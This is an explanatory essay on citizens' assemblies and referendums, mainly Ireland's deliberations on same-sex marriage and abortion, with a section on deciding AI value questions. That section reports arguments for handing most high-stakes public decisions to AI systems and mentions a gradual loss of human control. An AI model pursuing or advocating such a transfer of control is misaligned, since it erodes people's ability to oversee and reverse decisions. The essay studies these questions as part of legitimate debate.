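# Citizens' Assemblies and Referendums on Deep Moral Questions, and Their Use for Value Questions About AI

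## What are citizens' assemblies and referendums, and which questions about AI might go to them?

A citizens' assembly is a group of citizens, picked by lottery, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it over several meetings and vote on recommendations. A referendum is a vote by the whole electorate on a stated question. Governments have used the two, alone or one after the other, on moral disputes such as abortion and same-sex marriage that their parliaments had failed to settle for years. Some people who build or study artificial intelligence now face moral questions that they don't think AI developers should answer for everyone else. Whether a country could put these questions to an assembly, a referendum or both depends on how the institutions work and what sort of question they can handle.

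A citizens' assembly is the most elaborate kind of *mini-public*, political scientists' term for a deliberating body chosen by lottery to resemble the population. *Deliberation* means discussion in which people weigh reasons and evidence and may change their minds before deciding. *Sortition* means filling a public role by lottery, usually with some adjustment so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. The ancient Athenians also used lotteries, but Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a 2020 survey for the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), traces the modern assembly to British Columbia in 2004. The Canadian province wanted ordinary citizens, rather than politicians with party loyalties, to help design a new voting system.

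### How an assembly works

An assembly begins with a remit, the question that a government, parliament or city puts to it. A question such as "Should the law on assisted dying change, and if so how?" gives members far more options than a yes or no vote on a finished bill. The commissioning body also has to say what it will do with the answer. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, part of a handbook for organisers, allows at least two months to get that commitment and design the process.

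The commissioning body then usually has an independent organisation run the lottery and the meetings. Česnulaitytė explains in *Key trends* that this helps members and onlookers trust that the commissioning body did not pick the members or slant the evidence. In the OECD's 2020 data, the organisation was a specialist private firm in 37% of cases and a non-profit in 29%.

The lottery tends to have two stages. Organisers first post invitations, typically 10,000 to 20,000, to a random sample of the population. They then draw at random from those who accept, using quotas so that the final group resembles the country's population. People who accept may differ from those who don't, and quotas for age and sex do not fully correct for that. The handbook allows two more months for the lottery.

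Members then learn about the issue from experts, campaigners and people it affects, who appear in person and take questions. Members can commonly ask for further witnesses if they think something is missing, and the meetings are spread over so many weekends partly to give organisers time to find these extra speakers. An advisory group with a range of views often oversees the material. According to *Citizens' assemblies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, organisers may put the presentations and briefing papers online but keep the members' discussions off the record.

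Between presentations, the members talk in plenary and in small groups. Each small group has a trained facilitator who has no stake in the result and makes sure everyone gets to speak. Members discuss the options and the drawbacks of each, and draft recommendations together. At the end, all members vote on the final set, most often by majority. The assembly then produces a detailed report, often with a minority report for views that lost the vote.

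Assemblies of this kind advise but do not legislate, and what happens to their reports depends on the country. In Ireland, a dedicated parliamentary committee considers the report and then reports to the government, which can refuse any recommendation but has to say why.

Other mini-publics simplify this process. A *citizens' jury* goes through the same phases with fewer people in fewer days. In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey participants' opinions and publish how they changed, instead of asking for joint recommendations. In November 2025, according to Stanford FSI, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll on how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Meta and Microsoft were among the firms involved.

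### Size, length and cost

Published averages for assemblies differ considerably, mostly because people disagree about what counts as an assembly. In 2020, Česnulaitytė applied a strict definition, reclassified five self-described assemblies as juries, and counted six assemblies. The Institute for Government counted 89 using the OECD's 2023 database.

| Source | Type | Cases | Average members | Average meeting days | Weeks from first to last meeting | Average cost |
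|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Česnulaitytė, 2020 data | Assembly | 6 | 90 | 18.8 | 47 | €1.82 million |
| Institute for Government, 2023 data | Assembly | 89 | 85 | 9 | 17 | £758,000 |
| Česnulaitytė, 2020 data | Jury | 115 | 34 | 4.1 | 5 | €67,000 |
| Institute for Government, 2023 data | Jury | 231 | 46 | 5 | 9 | £84,000 |

The costs are the least reliable numbers here, since only some organisers reported them. For a national assembly on a hard constitutional or moral question, the first row is probably the better guide, because the strict definition selects for that kind of case.

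The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 mini-publics of all types in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected participants. Mehr Demokratie's *2025 review* (2026), which uses a looser definition, reports over 400 citizens' assemblies in Germany alone. Most of these processes dealt with subjects other than deep moral questions. Of the 148 that the OECD recorded from 2021 to 2023, 103 were local or regional, and 60 dealt with the environment. In the 2020 data, the most common subject was urban planning. So a claim that assemblies work, if it is based on the whole database, is based largely on cases about roads, hospitals and climate plans. There are few moral cases, and they need to be examined individually.

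### Referendums, and three ways to combine the pieces

Referendums are *binding* or *advisory*. The result of a binding referendum legally determines whether a constitutional amendment or an act takes effect. Ireland's constitution, for instance, can change only if voters approve the amendment. After an advisory referendum, the legislature remains legally free to do something else. Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the European Union was advisory, but the government had told voters it would carry out whatever they decided, and there was little political freedom to do otherwise. An advisory vote can therefore have more force than its legal status suggests. That status matters most when the result is close, turnout is low or the question was vague, because a parliament may then be willing, as well as legally free, to depart from the result.

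Three arrangements of these parts are worth comparing.

1. *An assembly followed by a vote.* The assembly recommends, government or parliament turns the recommendation into a proposal, and the electorate decides. Ireland did this on abortion.
2. *An assembly followed by parliament.* The assembly recommends and elected representatives decide, with no referendum.
3. *A vote alone.* Voters decide on a question that politicians or petitioners wrote, and no randomly chosen body has examined it first.

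Some processes combine features of citizens' assemblies and referendums. In the United States, organisers of a *Citizens' Initiative Review* bring together about 22 citizens for four or five days to study a measure already on the ballot, then send voters the citizens' statement of the key facts and arguments. The review gives voters better information, but it is much weaker than a process in which citizens help shape the question.

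### What makes a moral question deep

Disputes can be bitter without raising deep moral questions. In 2018 health authorities in the Forest of Dean, in the west of England, asked a citizens' jury to choose a location for a new hospital. People in the losing town might well be angry, but the dispute is largely about facts such as travel times, and the town could get a clinic or a better bus service in return.

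Abortion is different in two ways. First, two people can agree on every medical fact about a twelve-week fetus and still disagree about whether a woman may end the pregnancy. Second, some people see compromise as complicity. If a law permits abortion up to twelve weeks, someone who believes that the fetus has a full right to life will see a licence to kill for twelve weeks, and someone who believes that a woman has complete authority over her own body will see forced pregnancy from the thirteenth week. Each may accept the law as the best on offer, but neither has got half of what they wanted, whereas people who compromise over a town's new bus service can.

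Some moral disagreements are deeper than others, and people can't always tell in advance how deep one is. Most moral disputes mix values with mistaken beliefs, and members of an assembly may find after three weekends of evidence that they disagreed about less than they thought. The Institute for Government reports that some advocates think assemblies suit topics with no technically right answer, and give assisted dying as an example. That seems right, because experts have no special claim to settle such topics, but deliberation won't necessarily bring people together on them.

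### Intent alignment and the plan to decide later

Much of the work on making advanced AI safe aims to build AI that tries to do what we want, which is a narrower goal than making AI good. The researcher Paul Christiano called this narrower goal *intent alignment* on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). His stereotype of the opposite is a system whose goal is a long-run future containing a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish.

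"Trying" makes this a claim about the system's aims, so an intent-aligned system can still misunderstand or make mistakes. People still have to decide "what we want." An intent-aligned system will do its best to draft a statute that gives AI systems legal protection, or one that denies them any, depending on which it is asked for.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses this target alongside several others. An AI could follow a person's literal instructions, as in the story of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for. It could instead follow the person's intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, or the preferences they would have if rational and informed. It could also serve the person's interests, or do what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". Gabriel finds intentions inadequate because people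 can intend harmful things, and favours principles that limit what a user may direct an AI to do, so there must be some way to choose those principles.

Gabriel argues that more data about human behaviour won't supply them, because what people do and believe doesn't settle what they ought to do. Discovering the true moral theory wouldn't be enough either. People hold a variety of reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live, and someone who had found the truth could probably not persuade the rest by evidence and argument alone. Building that theory into powerful machines anyway would impose it on them. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles rather than for the true ones, and considers three: looking for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society;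 and democratic discussion and voting. The democratic route has a particular advantage, because principles that people have actually endorsed bind them in a way that merely well-justified ones do not. Gabriel leaves open who should vote, in what forum and by what rule.

Combining intent alignment with this pluralism suggests a plan in which developers first build AI that reliably tries to do what people want, and people answer the contested moral questions later, with the AI's help. A question postponed in this way is a *deferred value question*. The plan is appealing because it stops a few engineers from deciding the morality of the future. Gabriel adds that past societies accepted grave injustices as normal, and ours may be doing so too, so it would be a mistake to tie AI closely to today's morality.

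Gabriel also has a reservation about this plan, which assumes that engineers can finish the technical work and then load in whatever values people choose. The way they build a system may affect which values it can take. For example, a system trained to maximise a numerical reward fits moral theories that maximise some good more easily than it fits theories of rights. Gabriel was writing in 2020 about reinforcement learning, and the example is weaker now that language models can discuss rights at length. But the general worry stands, because technical decisions could rule out some values while everyone believes they can still be chosen.

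Some philosophers have imagined leaving such questions to a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Hanson (2021) rejects the idea in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, which collects proposed durations ranging from Toby Ord's "centuries (or more)" to William MacAskill's "perhaps… a million years". Whatever its merits as an ideal, a long reflection would require somebody to have the power to stop everyone else from acting in the meantime, and granting that power would already be a large political decision.

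In a more recent paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect far less time. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. People would face some moral and political choices before they had AI they could trust to help, and some agreements, such as those on sharing power, are feasible only before then. Good AI advisers would speed up decisions, but the speed of human thought and institutional schedules would still limit the pace. At ten times the usual rate of change, about nine years' worth of new technology would arrive during the 47 weeks of a full-length assembly, and any referendum would take further time. The forecast may be wrong, but even a much smaller acceleration would be a problem for an institution that needs four months before its members can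 first meet.

Deferral also leaves open who decides. "Humans will answer later" could mean a company board, a president, a parliament or the electorate. Assemblies and referendums are two possible ways to decide, and two questions serve to test them.

### Two test questions

*Should the law protect any AI systems for their own sake?* The law already forbids wrecking somebody's server, but it does so to protect the owner. Protecting a system for its own sake would resemble a law against cruelty to animals, which limits what owners may do because the animal can suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse count the rights of digital beings among the issues that need institutions early. The question is partly about whether such systems can feel anything, a factual matter on which experts may still disagree when a country has to act. It is also deep in the sense above. People who agreed on how a system works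 could still disagree about whether it is owed anything, and one side could see partial protection as tolerating cruelty while the other saw it as sacrificing human interests to machines.

*Should any public decisions pass permanently to AI?* A transfer is permanent if later voters could not take the decision back by ordinary means. Using AI to draft a budget doesn't meet that definition, and neither does letting it run a benefits office under a law that parliament can repeal next year. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described how pressure to hand over decisions might build. In his example, an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and gives a reason that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. If they always refuse what they can't follow, they permanently give up a large range of things AI could do for them.

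Some writers want to go further than occasional approval. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein (writing as Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that weigh moral arguments and change their priorities in response, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Adelstein thinks this would be much better than locking in the values people hold today. On a podcast from the research group Forethought, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed how this might happen in politics, whether through elected AI representatives, political rights for digital minds, or a gradual loss of human control that nobody decides on. They also discussed whether humans should be able to reverse it. Political rights for digital minds would raise both test questions at once, since an AI system with a vote would have its own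 legal standing and a share in public decisions.

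## How did Ireland decide on same-sex marriage and abortion?

In 1983, 66.9% of Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which committed the state to defending the right to life of the unborn, "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother". Abortion was already a crime under an 1861 statute that Ireland had inherited from Britain, but opponents of abortion feared that judges or legislators would one day relax the law. The amendment prevented both from doing so. Only another referendum could undo it, and in Ireland only parliament can put a constitutional amendment to the voters.

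Politicians put abortion to a referendum in 1992, after the Supreme Court ruled that a suicidal fourteen-year-old, pregnant after a rape, could lawfully have an abortion because her life was at risk. Voters rejected an amendment that would have excluded the risk of suicide as a ground for abortion. They accepted two others, which protected women's freedom to travel abroad for an abortion and to get information about services there. In 2002, a second attempt to exclude the risk of suicide failed by less than one percentage point.

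De Londras and Markicevic (2018) point out in *Reforming abortion law in Ireland* that every proposal on the substance of the law since 1983 had aimed to tighten it. No government had asked voters whether they wanted a more liberal law. Yet when United Nations bodies criticised the ban, Irish governments replied that it was the will of the people. Reopening the subject was likely to anger a large group of voters whatever the outcome, so most politicians left it alone.

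### Marriage: one weekend, with politicians in the room

Ireland first tried a new procedure on same-sex marriage. In 2012 the government set up a Constitutional Convention to consider possible amendments on that and other subjects, from the voting age to the offence of blasphemy. A polling company picked 66 citizens at random, within quotas. Political parties nominated 33 politicians, roughly in line with their strength in parliament, and an independent chairman, Tom Arnold, ran the meetings.

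The Convention on the Constitution (2013) reports that it spent one weekend in April 2013 on same-sex marriage. A barrister explained that Irish courts had always understood marriage in the constitution to mean the union of a man and a woman. An academic expert on families spoke next. Three groups in favour of change then shared half an hour, and three religious groups against it, including the Catholic bishops, shared another. Members talked at their tables and questioned a panel of commentators. On the Sunday morning they reviewed the draft ballot papers and voted.

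Members backed same-sex marriage by 79 votes to 19. At least 45 of the 66 citizens must have voted yes, even if all 33 politicians and the chairman did too. Members also preferred, by 78 to 17, a directive amendment, under which parliament *shall* legislate for same-sex marriage, to a permissive one, under which it *may*. The permissive version would have allowed a later parliament to decline to legislate.

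The government had promised only to respond within four months and to arrange a debate in parliament. Carolan (2017), in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*, observed that it rejected or ignored the vast majority of the Convention's recommendations, but it accepted the one on same-sex marriage. It gave the justice department and the attorney general the job of drafting the amendment, according to MerrionStreet's *Referendum on same-sex marriage to take place in first half of 2015*. Their wording followed neither of the Convention's formulas and stated directly that two people may marry, in accordance with law, whatever their sex.

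In May 2015, voters approved same-sex marriage with 62% in favour, according to Carnegie UK's *Citizens' Assembly of Ireland*. On the same day, they rejected another proposal from the Constitutional Convention, to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates.

### Abortion: five weekends, and no politicians

Pressure over the Eighth Amendment had grown by then. The Council of Europe traces much of it to the death of a woman from sepsis after a hospital refused her an abortion during a miscarriage. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Ireland had subjected another woman to inhuman treatment by criminalising abortion when her fetus had a fatal condition. Yet before that year's election, the largest party, Fine Gael, promised only an assembly to discuss the issue, and its main rival left abortion out of its manifesto.

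Fine Gael then needed independents to form a government. One of them, Katherine Zappone, who had sat in the Convention as a senator and had campaigned for repeal, insisted on the assembly. Many campaigners suspected it was a way to stall, since a minority government might well fall before it had to act on the members' recommendations.

The new body had 99 citizens and a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, as chair. This time there were no politicians, probably because many of them preferred to keep their distance from abortion, according to *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018). Recruiters from the polling company RED C went door to door to fill quotas for sex, age, social class and region. Members received no fee, and many dropped out. Over the Assembly's fifteen months, 152 people held its 99 places, and only 76 came to the first meeting.

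Critics had reason to question how well such a group represented the country. Carolan, a law professor who took part in one of its sessions, noted that members, unlike jurors, don't have to serve, so they are likely to be people with time, interest and self-confidence. Laffoy answered that the sample was as representative as 99 people could be. In early 2018 the organisers discovered a worse problem, which was that seven recent recruits had not been properly selected at random. Because some votes on how to run referendums had been close, the organisers declared those results uncertain. The seven had joined between December 2017 and January 2018, months after the votes on abortion, so they can't have affected those votes. But the episode showed how much an assembly's claim to represent the public depends on how a few recruiters select people door to door.

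Laffoy later gave a parliamentary committee a full account of the evidence, and the Irish parliament published it (Oireachtas, 2017). The first weekend, in November 2016, covered the history of the amendment and the existing law. The second and third covered topics that members had requested: fatal fetal abnormalities, rape, trends abroad, and what happened to Irish women who travelled to Britain. Members spent the fourth hearing about the legal options, listening to the recorded stories of six women, and questioning 17 advocacy and representative groups. They voted during the fifth weekend. A total of 25 experts gave evidence.

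Laffoy picked experts she judged able to give impartial facts, and paired opposing speakers only on the ethics, where one argued from the moral status of the fetus and another from a woman's reproductive autonomy. Irish broadcasters and the Convention had tended instead to give each side equal time throughout. The advocacy groups had their own day, balanced between the two sides.

Opponents of abortion objected to the choice of experts. Duffy's *'Fair, balanced, impartial': Chair defends Citizens' Assembly at Oireachtas abortion committee* reports that Senator Rónán Mullen told Laffoy that some of them "may have been experts but they were not neutral". Mullen also complained that the Assembly had never considered the thousands of lives that, in his view, the amendment had saved. Laffoy replied that the information had been neutral and that the Assembly was "fair, balanced, impartial". In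 *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, the British anti-abortion group SPUC called the process flawed from the start and pointed to witnesses from BPAS, which provides abortions in Britain, and the Guttmacher Institute, an American research body that supports abortion rights.

Both could be partly right. Opponents of abortion may not trust a doctor from an abortion provider to describe a procedure, even if the description is accurate. Mullen's point about lives saved is harder to answer, because leaving a topic off a programme of neutral facts is still a choice, and a rival witness might have corrected it. Giving the sides equal time would also have had a drawback, since members would have spent the first weekends working out whom to believe about basic medicine and law.

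About 13,000 people and groups sent submissions to the assembly, and members received a random sample with the personal stories marked. De Londras and Markicevic found hardly any sign that submissions other than these first-person accounts played a part in the deliberations.

In surveys after each weekend, most members told Farrell and colleagues that they could speak freely and that others respected what they said, though they were less sure that nobody had dominated the discussions. The Assembly's secretariat helped pay for the research, and members knew that the organisers would see the results, which is a reason to give the favourable ratings slightly less weight.

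### The ballots

Laffoy had planned four weekends and added a fifth so that members would not have to rush the vote. The transcript from the Citizens' Assembly (2017) shows that they spent much of 22 and 23 April arguing over what to vote on. The result of each ballot determined the next question.

In Ballot 1, members voted on whether to keep Article 40.3.3 in full. This part of the constitution contained the Eighth Amendment and the 1992 clauses on travel and information. A majority for keeping it would have ended the voting, but members voted 79 to 12 (87%) against.

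Ballot 2 asked whether to delete the article or to replace or amend it. Campaigners outside had been marching for "repeal", so deletion looked like the bolder choice, but the legal advice complicated it. Brian Murray, a barrister, had set out three things that might follow from simple deletion:

- Parliament might be free to make whatever abortion law it liked, which Murray thought most likely.
- Judges might decide that the constitution had implicitly protected the unborn before 1983 and did so again.
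- Judges might decide that a pregnant woman's rights to privacy and autonomy outweighed most other considerations.

Laffoy went over these possibilities just before the vote and stressed that nobody could be certain. Members chose replacement by 50 to 39.

Some of them regretted it within hours. One member, who said she spoke for 13, complained that the organisers had put too much weight on the uncertainty immediately before the ballot, without offering another lawyer's opinion. Another member found it insulting to suggest that anybody had misled them, and others objected to lobbying in the room. Laffoy read out her notes, said she saw nothing misleading in them, and refused to repeat the ballot.

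Six changed votes would have reversed the result, so the complaint deserved an answer. It's less clear that a reversal would have changed much. Both options led to the same questions about what abortion law should contain, and members who wanted parliament to be free to decide had a sound reason to write that into the constitution rather than hope judges would infer it.

Ballot 3 was on whether the new text should leave the whole subject to parliament or limit what parliament could do. Before voting, members took up one table's suggestion and added "any rights of the pregnant woman" to both options, which had mentioned only termination and the unborn. Another member wanted to remove the reference to the unborn from the first option. Laffoy would not put that to a vote, after her legal advisers warned that without the reference a court could use unwritten rights of the unborn to restrict parliament.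 Members voted 51 to 38 to leave the matter to parliament.

On the Sunday they turned to the content of the law. The organisers' draft listed eight reasons for which abortion might be legal. That morning the list grew to thirteen, because members asked to add lesser risks to health alongside the "serious" ones, as well as socio-economic reasons. For each reason, members could choose never, up to 12 weeks of pregnancy, up to 22 weeks, no time limit, or no opinion. The table gives the votes for seven of the thirteen.

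| Reason | Never | Up to 12 weeks | Up to 22 weeks | No time limit | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life | 1 | 8 | 12 | 62 | 99% |
| Serious risk to her mental health | 8 | 15 | 24 | 35 | 90% |
| Rape | 9 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 89% |
| Fetal abnormality likely to be fatal before or soon after birth | 10 | 6 | 18 | 53 | 89% |
| Significant abnormality, not likely to be fatal | 17 | 9 | 32 | 25 | 80% |
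| Socio-economic reasons | 23 | 24 | 30 | 6 | 72% |
| No restriction as to reasons | 29 | 25 | 23 | 4 | 64% |

For the last column, the organisers counted everyone who would allow abortion for that reason at some stage of pregnancy, and left out those with no opinion. They then took the most popular time limit among the supporters. On rape, two limits tied, and Laffoy used her casting vote for 22 weeks.

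The 64% in the bottom row, which became the headline, represents 52 of the 81 members who gave a view. Of those 52, 25 supported a limit of twelve weeks, 23 supported twenty-two weeks and 4 wanted no limit. *Citizens' Assembly Overwhelmingly Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access* (McGrath and Baker, 2017) reported that 44% of members had voted for unrestricted access up to 22 weeks, but the figure was 44% of the 52 supporters, or about a quarter of everyone who voted.

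Twelve weeks won by only two votes, but it fairly reflected members' views. If the 81 members were ordered from "never" to "no time limit", the middle member would have chosen twelve weeks. The counting rule worked less well for abortion on socio-economic grounds. The most popular limit among supporters was 22 weeks, with 30 votes, yet 47 of the 83 members who gave a view had chosen either twelve weeks or never. Because the rule ignored opponents when setting the limit, it could produce a recommendation more permissive than most members wanted. Asking members to rank the limits, or counting "never" as the strictest limit, would have avoided this.

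### Through parliament to the vote

Laffoy sent her report to parliament in June 2017. A committee of members from both houses considered it and could have recommended a narrower change or none. Carolan thought the Assembly had been more liberal than most members of the lower house would have been on their own, and the prime minister, Leo Varadkar, had publicly doubted that voters would agree with the Assembly.

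The committee took its own evidence during the autumn and reported in December. It agreed that the article should be removed, but preferred to delete it without replacing it. Three members, all opponents of abortion, refused to sign and published a minority report that attacked the committee's work and its focus. The government then returned to the Assembly's approach (Harris, 2018, *Bridging representative and direct democracy*). Its bill replaced the article with one sentence: "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy." Both houses had to pass the bill before it could go to a referendum, and either the government or the lower house could have ended the process at that stage.

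Before the vote, the government also published the law it meant to introduce if the amendment passed. As De Londras and Markicevic summarise it, a woman could have an abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks, after a three-day wait. From then until the fetus could survive outside the womb, she could have one only if there was a risk to her life or of serious harm to her health. There was no time limit if the fetus had a condition likely to kill it before birth or within 28 days afterwards.

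The politicians kept the Assembly's most contested recommendation, abortion up to twelve weeks without having to give a reason, but cut back much of the rest. The draft law had no separate ground for socio-economic reasons or for non-fatal fetal abnormalities, both of which the Assembly had supported up to 22 weeks. It also allowed abortion for serious risks to health only until the fetus could survive outside the womb, whereas the Assembly's most popular choice had been no time limit.

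Publishing the draft gave voters a much better idea of what a yes vote would lead to. It also gave opponents a specific law to campaign against, and they could argue that someone who wanted abortion in cases of rape or fatal abnormality should still vote no. But the draft was a political promise. Voters were deciding only whether to change the constitution, and the new clause did not mention the twelve-week limit.

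The main parties let their members campaign for either side, and civil groups ran most of both campaigns. On 25 May 2018, voters removed the Eighth Amendment by 66.4% to 33.6%, on a turnout of 64%. Voters had added it 35 years earlier by almost exactly the same margin. They could have rejected the change, as they rejected two amendments in 2024 that followed a later assembly. Parliament passed the abortion law in December 2018, broadly following the draft. A later parliament can widen or narrow the law by an ordinary vote, the arrangement that 51 members of the Assembly had chosen in their third ballot.

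## Did Ireland's assemblies change how people voted?

Irish voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018, both times after an assembly had recommended it, but most of the evidence suggests that the majority for change existed before the assemblies. The yes side won 66.4% of the vote on abortion. For the Assembly to have decided that result, more than 16 in every 100 voters must have voted yes because of it, and nobody has found an effect close to that size.

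### Age, religion and the 2018 vote

The best data on the abortion vote come from an exit poll that Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020) analysed in *The death of conservative Ireland?* Interviewers questioned 3,779 people leaving 175 polling stations, covering every constituency. Of these, 69.4% said they had voted yes, three percentage points more than in the actual result.

Age and churchgoing both made a large difference. Among voters under 25, 87% voted yes, compared with 30% of those over 75. Among people who went to church at least once a week, 38% voted yes, compared with 83% of everyone else. The two factors overlap a good deal, since 81% of the oldest voters went to church regularly and only 11% of those under 30 did. But age mattered even among weekly churchgoers, with 67% of those under 45 voting yes and 40% of older ones. That last comparison excludes supporters of Fianna Fáil,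 a centre-right party whose members were divided on repeal, and of the smallest parties.

These differences had built up over decades. In 1973, 90% of Irish people went to mass every week, and by 2018 the figure among voters in the exit poll was 30%. *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2015) examines whether individuals had become more liberal or more liberal people had joined the electorate. It compares the 2015 vote with the 1992 votes on abortion, matching people by year of birth. People in their late teens and early twenties in 1992 voted much as people in their forties did in 2015, and the generations that had reached voting age since 1992 were considerably more liberal. Votes on marriage and abortion are only roughly comparable, but the pattern fits a country that changed largely because its voters were replaced, which no assembly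 could have had much to do with.

### Did knowing about the Assembly matter?

An assembly might still have had some effect on top of these long trends. In 2018 the researchers put three true-or-false statements about the Assembly to about a third of the voters in the exit poll:

- Randomly selected citizens had discussed abortion there.
- Only citizens who favoured repeal were represented.
- Experts had informed the discussion.

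Voters who got more of these right were more likely to have voted yes. Elkink and colleagues used a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each trait is related to the odds of a yes vote, holding constant age, class, education, religion, churchgoing, party and the voter's own opinion on abortion. Each additional correct answer was associated with about 1.4 times the odds of a yes vote (a coefficient of 0.347). For a voter who otherwise had a 60% chance of voting yes, the chance would rise to about 68%.

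That result comes from 771 voters who responded to all three statements. When the researchers counted missing answers as wrong, the coefficient fell to 0.179, which would raise our voter's chance from 60% to only 64%.

Voters' trust in the Assembly, which they rated from 0 to 10, made no detectable difference to whether they voted yes (the coefficient was 0.026, with a standard error three times as large). This fits poorly with a popular theory that assemblies influence voters because people who are too busy to study a question take the word of citizens like themselves who have studied it. If many Irish voters had done so, those who trusted the Assembly should have been noticeably more likely to vote yes than those who didn't.

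Knowledge of the Assembly may have gone with a yes vote because the Assembly persuaded some of the people who heard about it. But supporters of repeal also had more reason to follow and remember an Assembly that had come out on their side. Controlling for people's opinions on abortion deals with this only partly, because two people can give the same score out of ten and care about the subject to different degrees. The researchers also couldn't control for general political knowledge or satisfaction with the government, since the poll had put those questions to other voters. The people who knew how the Assembly worked may simply have been people who follow politics.

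On the second of the three statements, the researchers may have recorded hostility to the Assembly as ignorance about it. Some opponents of abortion thought that the organisers had stacked the Assembly, and a voter who believed this might well have answered that only supporters of repeal were represented.

Elkink and colleagues conclude that the deliberative phase "undoubtedly" improved the information available to voters and contributed to the decisive result, but a single survey on polling day cannot establish that much. To separate persuasion from the other explanations, researchers would have had to interview the same voters before and after the Assembly, or tell a random half of them about it.

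The earlier paper on same-sex marriage has a similar finding and much the same weakness. After the vote, Elkink and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adults by telephone, using four statements to test their knowledge of the Constitutional Convention. People who knew more about it were slightly more likely to have voted yes, but no more likely to have voted at all. General knowledge is a less likely explanation here, because people's scores on the Convention had almost no relation to their scores on what the referendum would change. However, 87% of the sample said they had voted, while actual turnout was 60.5%, so either the survey reached unusually engaged citizens or many people misremembered.

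### The public got there first

The Assembly's own researchers tracked members' views with questionnaires at the start and end of every weekend, but the organisers didn't allow questions about abortion until the third weekend (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020, *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*). On that Saturday, 55 of 89 members disagreed with keeping the constitutional position on abortion as it was, 8 agreed and 25 took neither side. By the end of the fifth weekend, 75 of 87 disagreed.

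Most of the change in opinion came from undecided members, and members without a university degree shifted more than graduates. How much members thought they knew made no difference. *When do deliberative citizens change their opinions?*, a study of an earlier Irish exercise, reported a somewhat different pattern, in which people under 65 with middling levels of knowledge were the most likely to change their minds.

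It is unclear why the undecided moved. They may have found the evidence convincing, or they may have been swayed by the way the group already leaned. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a group tends to drift further in the direction it first leaned, because its members hear more arguments on that side and want to be accepted by the others. Other researchers found no systematic drift of this kind in a Finnish experiment on immigration. Farrell and colleagues say they don't have the data to decide between the two explanations in the Irish case.

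Members first gave their views on abortion after two weekends of hearings, so some might have changed their minds by then. As a rough check, the researchers had asked from the start whether the constitution in its current form should change. On the first Saturday, 53% of members agreed that it should, close to the 52% in a national survey. But only 5% of members disagreed, compared with 22% of the public, and 41% were neutral, compared with 26%. Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives had stayed away. The recruiters told people that they would be discussing abortion, at a time when newspapers were covering the repeal campaign heavily, and someone who felt at odds with the public mood may not have wanted to spend five weekends on it.

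For the same national survey, pollsters telephoned 1,029 adults around the start of March 2017, shortly before the Assembly voted, and asked how they would vote in a referendum to repeal the Eighth Amendment. Of those adults, 38% were in favour, 23% were against, 23% didn't know and 16% preferred not to say. Among those who gave a preference, the split was 62% to 38% in favour. Thirteen later polls by five companies averaged 65% to 35%, and the referendum result was 66.4% to 33.6%. The balance of declared opinion therefore moved by about four points over fourteen months that included the Assembly's vote, the parliamentary committee and the whole referendum campaign.

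The majority also existed before 2017. In an exit poll at the February 2016 general election, before the Assembly existed, voters placed themselves on a scale from 0 (a total ban on abortion) to 10 (abortion freely available to any woman who wants it). The average was just over 6, and 46% chose 7 or more.

The Assembly and the public both favoured changing the constitutional article on abortion, but support was about twenty points higher in the Assembly. On the question closest to the referendum's, whether to keep the article as it stood, 87% of members were for change, and 66% of voters later backed repeal. People sometimes compare the referendum result with the 64% of members who backed abortion without restriction as to reasons, but the two figures answer different questions and their closeness is a coincidence.

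The Assembly could still have influenced the campaign. Nearly four in ten people had given no preference in March 2017, and most of them could have ended up voting No. Farrell and colleagues point out that well-funded No campaigns had swung opinion in earlier Irish referendums on moral questions. In 1986 nearly two thirds of voters rejected divorce. The Assembly may have helped to hold together an existing majority, which would be a smaller effect than creating one and much harder to measure.

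### What is an assembly for, if the majority already exists?

Even if Irish voters already wanted change, only politicians can put a question on the ballot, and for years they had been afraid to. An assembly that recommended change could therefore still be useful, despite the philosopher Cristina Lafont's worry that mini-publics could be superfluous.

The Constitutional Convention seems to have mainly affected politicians. Enda Kenny, then prime minister, was socially conservative by instinct and had avoided saying what he thought about same-sex marriage. His coalition's programme for government didn't promise a referendum on it, so he could easily have put one off. Elkink and colleagues argue that the size of the Convention's majority, and the press interest in it, left him little choice but to endorse the recommendation, which he did fairly quickly. All the parties also had politicians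 taking part in the Convention. None of the parties later tried to exploit the issue or hold it up in parliament, and Elkink and colleagues largely credit the Convention for that.

This is a judgement about politicians' motives and nobody can test it statistically. The timing fits, though.

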